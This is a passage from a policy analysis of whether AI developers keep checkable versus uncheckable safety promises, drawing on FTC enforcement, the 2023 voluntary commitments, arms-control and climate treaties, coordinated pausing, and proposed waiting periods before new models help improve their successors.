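The engineers who write B's grading code know whether graders can read the chain of thought. A fact that A cannot learn may therefore be well known to some of B's staff, and B has to consider how they would react to a breach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the promise would save B $50 million, and that replacing each engineer who resigned over it would cost $4 million in pay and lost time. If 20 engineers resigned, replacing them would cost $80 million, and B would be better off keeping the promise. If only ten resigned, replacing them would cost $40 million, and B would gain $10 million by breaking it. How well the threat of resignations protects the promise depends on how many employees would hear of a breach, how much they would care, and how easily they could find work elsewhere.

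Recruits also help drive the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is in the lead.

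If Amodei is right, a company that attracts recruits through a practice its rivals lack has a reason to keep it up, though it loses some of that advantage when they adopt it too. But he gives no figures and calls the practice only "X", so outsiders can't check how often this has happened. Recruits can also cite only practices they have heard of, so a published risk report probably attracts more of them than a rule about graders does.

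Money also competes with reputation as an incentive. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and that rivals offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure sums. He grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals are open to revision once they hinder Anthropic.

So far there is little sign that developers suffer much for breaking or withdrawing a promise. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned after struggling to get computing power, and the company did not restore the team. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and by September Karpf, who is no admirer of the company, was describing it as the one winning the race. But Anthropic changed its policy openly and gave reasons. Customers and staff might react more strongly to a hidden breach.

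Staff don't always side with the people who are supposed to hold a company to its mission. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Many objected to how the board had acted and to its failure to explain itself, but they also had shares whose value depended on the company's success. Their threat defeated the board, which had the formal power to restrain the company.

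### The law on deceptive statements

A promise can also have legal consequences without a signed contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a law firm's summary of a policy the agency proposed in July 2026, defines deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The proposal states that AI products are not exempt.

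If B advertised that no grader reads its models' reasoning while knowing that one did, the FTC could investigate without any help from A. It could demand B's internal records and compare them with B's public claims, which might let it prove in court that a grader did read the reasoning, something A could never establish.

This test would miss several kinds of broken promise. The claim has to matter to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot by how its maker graded it during training. A broken promise is evidence of a lie only if B never intended to keep it or went on repeating it after the breach, so the test would not cover a promise that B meant when it made it and later abandoned openly. If B promised only to "prioritise safety", the FTC would have trouble finding a fact that contradicts the promise.

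Investors may care about promises that consumers ignore, because a breach could lead to lawsuits or a halted release. US securities law forbids misleading investors about facts that matter to their decisions. The law also covers private companies that sell shares, but a listing such as Anthropic's in November 2026 creates many more shareholders who could sue. Like the fines under SB 53, the risk of being sued gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

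The FTC is already examining some of the companies' statements. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, and that such investigations can end in civil penalties. The FTC later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An investigator would need to compare the marketing with the safety record to find a false safety claim.

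The FTC has not announced any finding against Anthropic or OpenAI. When the investigation became public, Keith (2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found a violation. The agency was also expected to examine METR, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, so the inquiry may reach the evaluators that rivals would rely on.

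An earlier case suggests how long this can take. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* describes the FTC's 2023 demand for documents from OpenAI, including its public statements about the limits and risks of its products. That inquiry was still open more than two years later, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). By then OpenAI had moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The prospect of an investigation may make managers more careful about what they say, but A could not rely on an inquiry this slow to learn of a breach in time to respond.

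### Boards, trusts and charters

A company can also make it harder for its managers to weaken a safety rule, for example by requiring a board vote, published reasons and 90 days' notice. This would give opponents inside the company time to organise and a formal chance to object, though it would not reveal a secret breach.

Anthropic has some of these features. Its safety framework required the board to approve changes, and in 2023 the company announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually choose most of its directors. Anthropic still dropped its pause pledge. Such procedures protect a promise only if some of the people who run them want to keep it, and Anthropic's directors may sincerely have thought the pledge no longer made sense.

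Charters have a similar weakness when the company that wrote them also interprets them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was careful about safety and came close to building human-level AI first. The charter suggests a possible trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would judge whether a rival had met it.

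Structure is stronger when outsiders can enforce it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take OpenAI to court over the terms on which they allowed its 2025 restructuring. Karpf likewise argues that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares embedded evaluators, work inside banks only because the government requires it, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines.

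### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 offer a rough test of whether developers keep unchecked promises less often than checkable ones. Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators word for word from the commitments. Two team members independently scored every company and initially agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

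The table gives the average score for each commitment. The last column is a rough judgement of how easily an outsider could tell whether a company had complied.

| Commitment | Average score | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and audio | 92% | Mostly |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Yes |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Partly |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% | Rarely |
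| Test models for dangers, with outside experts | 35% | Partly |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Partly, but the promise is vague |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Yes |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Rarely |

The last score, for protecting weights, is uncertain because the study's table gives Palantir full marks while its text lists Palantir among the companies with zero. A zero would lower the average to 17%. The first score is too high because companies that made no images or audio received credit automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

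A company can score zero on a commitment simply because it published no evidence of keeping it, so the 23% for weight security is weak evidence of how well companies protect their weights. For the same reason, the difference between the commitments at the two ends of the table may not show that companies keep checkable promises more often.

The commitments where silence almost certainly means failure are more informative. A reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, yet eight companies scored zero on this commitment. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. The companies published what helped them sell, and most left out safety results even though readers could notice that omission just as easily.

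The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored highest, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. They are large, prominent companies, so concern for reputation may explain some of the gap. They also have more staff to write the documents that earned points. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores don't measure whether a company did anything it would not have done without the pledge.

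### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provides for no inspectors to verify compliance. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Verification would have been difficult anyway, because much of the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons.

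The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of outwardly civilian laboratories and factories. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but got a detailed account only when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. South Africa, another party to the treaty, also ran a secret programme in the 1980s, as did Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified.

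Most of the more than 180 members of the Biological Weapons Convention have no known programme to develop such weapons. This is weaker evidence of promise-keeping than it seems, since many would never have built the weapons and a well-hidden programme would not be known. The United States is a more informative case because it already had the weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, before the treaty existed and without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

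The American decision contradicts the first premise only if giving up biological weapons was a sacrifice, and it probably wasn't much of one. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use. They also worried that poorer countries would copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A developer that renounces a training method it hardly needs is in a similar position, but one that promises to wait 60 days before using its best model for research would be giving up something it badly wants.

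### Keeping a promise and reassuring a rival

The American renunciation also failed to convince the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States still had a secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991. By then the United States had kept its word for about two decades. The Soviet programme might have continued anyway, but its managers could use the supposed American one to justify their work.

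The same could happen between developers. In the milder version of the race, A does best to be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. Suppose A believes that half of all developers keep their word and the other half break it whenever that benefits them. Both kinds will promise restraint, because they lose nothing by promising, so B's promise leaves A's estimate at 50% even if B is honest.

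A's estimate of B's honesty would change if B did something that honest developers do more often than dishonest ones. Suppose 60% of honest developers would publicly give up a large contract on safety grounds, while 20% of dishonest ones would do so to look good. If A initially thought B was 50% likely to be honest, it should raise that estimate to 75% after B gives up such a contract. This is one reason Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission matters to rivals. But a rival must be able to see the sacrifice and distinguish it from an ordinary business decision, which is difficult when a company delays a model without saying why.

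In the original prisoner's dilemma, A would not be careful even if it were certain what B would do, unless it expected B to respond later. If A expects no response, B's honesty might make B's own models safer without slowing A down.

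## Weak checkable agreements against ambitious uncheckable ones

Developers sometimes keep promises that nobody can check, so rivals who sign only checkable terms may give up something valuable. Suppose developers A and B must choose between two promises, and that the numbers here are invented. A promise to publish test results before every release cuts risk by 3 units for each developer that keeps it, and they keep it 90% of the time because everyone would notice a missing report. A promise to put safety ahead of speed in every decision cuts risk by 10 units for each developer that keeps it, but no outsider can tell whether they do.

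The publishing term yields an average of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 units, so the ambitious term is better if developers keep it more than 27% of the time. By coincidence, two-person teams kept 27% of their clear promises in the experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, while individuals kept 60%.

The break-even rate is higher if the danger comes mostly from the least careful developer, because a term then helps only when everyone keeps it. If A and B decide independently, both publish 81% of the time, which is worth 2.43 units. To match that, each would have to keep the ambitious term 49% of the time. With five developers, each would have to keep it 71% of the time.

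The value of the ambitious term also depends on who keeps it. Suppose scrupulous companies, which always keep it, make half of all frontier models, and the other companies never keep it. The term is worth 5 units at first. But the scrupulous companies work more slowly, and if their share shrinks by a fifth with each release, it falls from 50% to 40%, 32% and then about 26%. By the fourth release the ambitious term is worth less than the publishing term, although its running total stays ahead until the eighth, by which time the other companies make most frontier models.

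A weak term can also make people feel safer than they are. Fortune (2026) described two leading companies as competing to look the most attuned to safety without slowing so much that customers leave, and publishing reports is a good way to do that. If governments dropped other precautions worth 1 unit because the reports kept arriving, the publishing term would be worth only 1.7 units and the break-even rate would fall to 17%. An ambitious promise may reassure people even more, since it sounds better and nobody can publish a figure for how often companies break it. Without such a figure, A and B can only guess whether they are above the original break-even rate of 27%.

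### High compliance and shallow terms

A 90% compliance rate may mean that a term works or that it requires very little. Scholars of international agreements debated this in the 1990s. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties, partly because they negotiate terms that suit them and officials then follow the rules as routine. Chayes and Chayes attributed most shortfalls to vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that change takes, so they preferred clearer rules, reporting and practical help to sanctions.

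George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states keep most treaties because most ask for little more than states would do anyway. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. In the earlier pact, cooperation was worth 4 per period to B, cheating gained it 4, and A needed a 0.25 chance of noticing to deter cheating. Suppose a pact twice as deep makes cooperation worth 8 but raises the gain from cheating to 16. A then needs a 0.5 chance of noticing. If the depth doubles again, making cooperation worth 16 and the gain from cheating 64, A must be certain to notice.

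The record of AI developers supports both sides. OpenAI accidentally let its graders read the chain of thought. Chayes and Chayes would expect this kind of failure, and better tools for finding mistakes would help more than a fine. Anthropic's pause pledge fits Downs and colleagues better, because it was deep, nobody could punish a breach, and the company dropped it when keeping it looked harmful to its interests. The full compliance with the 2023 pledge to describe what models can do also fits their view better, because market forces encouraged it anyway.

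### Kyoto and Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of it. Other countries could check emissions fairly well using national inventories, so the protocol was both ambitious and checkable.

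The Kyoto Protocol's weakness was limited participation. The United States signed but never ratified it, and developing countries, including China, had no emissions limits. Canada was far above its target when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving, which spared it the penalty for missing the target. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part throughout had complied. Nine of them relied on credits from abroad, and many former communist countries had met their targets years earlier, when their industries collapsed. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

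Nearly every country has joined the 2015 Paris Agreement. Each must submit a climate target every five years and report on its progress, and anyone can check whether it has done so. But each country chooses its own target and breaks no legal duty by missing it. Each new target is supposed to be stronger than the last, but the committee that oversees compliance may not punish anyone. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that warming this century would reach 2.3–2.5°C if countries met all their targets and about 2.8°C under current policies, while the agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C. Most countries missed even the checkable deadline for new targets, with only about a dozen of nearly 200 members submitting them by February 2025.

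A pact between developers could fail as Kyoto did, because important parties stay out. Suppose A and B could check the ambitious term, so that members kept it 90% of the time. It would be worth 9 units if everyone joined, and would still be worth more than the publishing term if companies making more than 30% of frontier models joined. But the companies most likely to stay out are the ones that worry the others most, and they would gain ground on the members.

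The frontier safety frameworks that companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit resemble national pledges under the Paris Agreement, because each company sets and publishes its own thresholds. Unlike the Paris pledges, the frameworks are not required to become stronger with each version, and several companies have since weakened theirs.

### Stepping stone or ceiling

Defenders of weak agreements say these agreements lead to stronger ones. Karnofsky, for example, compares early commitments to the first versions of a product.

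The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is the best precedent for starting with a weak agreement and strengthening it. It first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chemicals. In 1990 its members agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Substitutes arrived quickly, and the treaty let members tighten limits on listed chemicals by a vote that bound everyone, without another round of ratification. The 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests had no such mechanism, and a full ban took another 33 years to agree.

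The opposing argument is that a weak agreement uses up the political pressure that could have produced a strong one. Suppose A and B have five years. The weak publishing term is worth 2.7 units a year, or 13.5 in all. If they refuse it and hold out for a strong checkable agreement, they get nothing in the first year and then have a 60% chance of 9 units a year for four years, which is worth 21.6 on average. If they sign the weak term, a strong agreement might still replace it after the first year. Signing is then better unless it cuts the chance of a strong agreement from 60% to below about 32%.

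A weak law could override stronger ones, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would update that part of the bill.

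In his November essay, Amodei instead wanted states to be free to go further, and he added that obeying federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly caused. thezvi strongly agreed with both points. They reduce the risk of lock-in, because states could still pass stricter rules and a company could not use a weak one as a defence. Some politicians want to skip the weak stage. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

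### Putting both kinds of term in one pact

A and B could sign the publishing term and also promise informally to put safety first. Economists have found that written terms can either weaken or strengthen such a promise.

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, modelled a firm that can reward a worker through a written contract for results a court can measure and an informal bonus for good work only the firm and the worker can see. The firm pays the bonus because breaking its word would end a valuable arrangement. If the written contract works well enough alone, the firm loses little by falling back on it, so the worker can no longer rely on the promised bonus.

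The same can happen to a pact. In the earlier example, B earned 10 per period under the pact and 6 after it collapsed. Suppose a law keeps some minimum testing in force even if the pact collapses, so B would then earn 8. B now loses only 2 per period from a collapse, instead of 4, and A needs a 0.5 chance of noticing a breach instead of 0.25. But the law may also limit what B can gain by cheating. If that gain falls from 4 to 2, a 0.25 chance is enough again. Baker and colleagues likewise found that written terms can support informal ones when they reduce the size of the bonus that the worker has to trust the firm to pay.

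*Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) shows that when a contract cannot cover everything, the parties may do better to leave out some terms that a court could enforce. Suppose developers A and B voluntarily warn each other about new ways of attacking their models. If A suspects that B's graders read the chain of thought, it can stop sending warnings until B explains itself. If a contract obliged A to send warnings whatever B did, A would lose this mild response and might have only a drastic one, such as leaving the pact.

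Formal and informal terms often appear together. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger (2002) surveyed managers who bought information services and found that more detailed contracts went with more cooperation. That may be because managers who already trust a supplier put more effort into the contract.

Checks may also change how people feel about a task. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) gave one player 120 points and let him pass any number to a second player, who received double. The second player could impose a minimum or leave the amount up to him. Imposing a minimum of 5 roughly halved the average amount passed, and a minimum of 10 also lowered it. A minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for the loss. Most players who passed less said that the minimum showed distrust and limited their freedom. Players reacted less badly when the experimenters set the minimum.

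Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants and mostly found that control did less harm than in the original, usually not enough to cancel its benefits. Still, the original result suggests a way to add checks without losing much goodwill. B's staff may resent an inspection that A demands out of distrust, but resent it less if the same law applies to every developer. A very low minimum is also the most likely to backfire, since it gains little and staff still take it as a sign that they aren't trusted.

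### Pausing when a test fails

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that frontier developers stop together when one of them finds a dangerous ability. Their scheme works like this:

1. Developers, or outsiders working for them, test each frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
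3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds.

This would protect a scrupulous developer from falling behind when it stops. But customers can see only whether a developer withdraws a model, not whether it stops training or unpublished research. Alaga and Schuett also leave open what counts as failing a test and when two models are similar. For example, OpenAI had classed its Astra model as critical in cyber operations before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Under the scheme, somebody would have had to decide whether Opus was similar enough to Astra to hold back.

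A failed test also stays private until the developer reports it. Reporting sets the developer back, so it is worthwhile only if the developer expects its rivals to stop too. A developer that doubts they will has reason to test less thoroughly. The default version of the scheme relies on goodwill, though Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes and giving outsiders the power to investigate.

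"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of its scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree with each other on when to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests models from several developers, all of which agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

A single auditor removes much of the problem, because B no longer has to rely on A to report its own failure. The auditor runs the same tests on every developer and can notify the others of a failure if its contracts allow it. Alaga and Schuett add that an intermediary may avoid some of the competition law problems, which they see as a major obstacle to the scheme. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company is known to have agreed to stop work because of a finding at the other.

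### Four ways to slow down, from simple to accurate

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and publishes policy proposals, set out four options for the US government in *How to pace the US frontier*.

| Option | Example | What auditors check | What could get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | What the chips are doing | Data stockpiled for later training, and efficiency gains by human researchers |
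| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | The shares, and whether the company published the work | Safety research that also makes models more capable |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which model did which work | AI research under another name |
| Risk cap | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk per month | Outside assessors estimate the risk | Errors, and pressure on the assessors |

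The numbers in the first three options are easier to check, but the AI Futures Project calls those measures "imperfect proxies" for reducing risk. The risk cap limits the danger itself, but nobody can confirm an estimate of 1% afterwards. The group says its example of 1% is enormously high. Three companies each running a 1% risk every month would together reach a total risk of about 42% after 18 months.

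Requiring companies to publish the research they do with computing power reserved for safety is a clever substitute for checking that the research is about safety. An auditor would struggle to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, as she would have with OpenAI's 20% pledge. If everything done with the reserved computing power is published, she doesn't have to, because a company that used it for capabilities would fund the work alone and share the results with its rivals. But a company may keep its best code out of this work to avoid publishing it, which makes the research less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests reserving about 5% at first, low enough that little is lost if companies spend it all on capabilities, and moving towards 25% once the rules work.

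Another weakness of a fixed share is that it slows progress most at an early stage, when the group thinks extra time is least valuable. The nine-month rule, by contrast, has little effect if AI hardly speeds up research and a large effect if AI speeds it up a lot. Sceptics and worriers can therefore both accept it, much as they can both sign an if-then commitment.

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap if governments can run it well, partly because it rewards both slowness and specific precautions, such as leaving the chain of thought out of training. But a hostile government could use a flexible risk estimate to punish a company it disliked. This would be harder with a rule about computing power, which applies to everyone equally and makes favouritism easier to spot.

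### Speed limits on AI that improves AI

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future, and they asked other developers to promise the same (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Few promises could be more ambitious, but outsiders might learn of a breach only when it was too late to respond. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's post set no numerical threshold or deadline.

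Amodei's essay proposed five principles for a law covering only companies at or near the frontier. The left-hand column follows Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*.

| Principle | What an outsider could check | What stays a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | That the company filed one, and when | Whether it is frank |
| Tests by a government or licensed testers, who can block release and internal training | Test dates and orders to stop | Which result is too dangerous |
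| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Their number, permissions and refused requests | Whether they asked the right questions |
| A speed limit, meaning a wait before a much more capable model may help improve the next one | Dates and usage logs | Which models count, and which research |
| Thresholds that block models without matching gains in safety | Whether a model crossed a capability threshold | Whether safety has kept up |

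The core of the speed limit is the easiest to check, because dates are easy to compare, but the limit would slow progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to test the shortest legal wait that Amodei proposed, 60 days, and Anthropic's 14-day trial. In their forecast, the 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" that, as Amodei wrote in September, could greatly reduce the risk.

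If companies kept a 60-day legal wait 90% of the time and the resulting delay shrank in proportion, the delay would be about 113 days. An uncheckable promise to slow down by a full year would do better only if companies kept it more than about 31% of the time. That threshold is close to the 27% in the invented example, and it depends on one uncertain forecast.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day delay Amodei offers is hopelessly little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Amodei in effect replies that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic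 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Outsiders cannot yet check Anthropic's own wait. Tech Trenches complains that the essay does not say who counts the 14 days, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log. The company also decides which work counts as exempt safety and security work. The delay in training its next model is slightly easier to confirm. Nobody outside saw the original schedule, but in its October prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic had told investors that it had postponed a training run for more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something.

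A waiting period could become much easier to check. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights) of each saved copy of a model. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, but the auditor cannot use the fingerprint to reconstruct the model. For a fixed number of days, initially 10 and possibly rising to 90, the company may use each copy only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one copy early for a single purpose.

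If an evaluator finds a model in use inside the company, she can compute its fingerprint and look up when the company filed it. A missing or recent filing would reveal a breach. She would also need usage logs, because a filing does not show that the model sat idle. The wait applies only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it. annawang would let the company first judge whether a model meets that threshold, and penalise the company if it judged wrongly.

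That judgement depends on measurements that developers currently control. The best outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which puts the rate at 1.9 times that before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on benchmark scores on Anthropic's own version of a public index, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A law that took effect when the rate of progress doubled would therefore apply under some methods and not others.

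Public models alone would not settle the question, because much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from models that Anthropic has not released. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) METR saw scores for unreleased models, but its readers saw much less. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A rival that needs the evidence to trust Anthropic's restraint could also use it to catch up.

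Even people with access to the same private data can disagree about whether a company has crossed its own safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A fixed waiting period would avoid that question because it would require only a finding that one model is much more capable than the last, which a licensed tester could make if the company handed over the right model.
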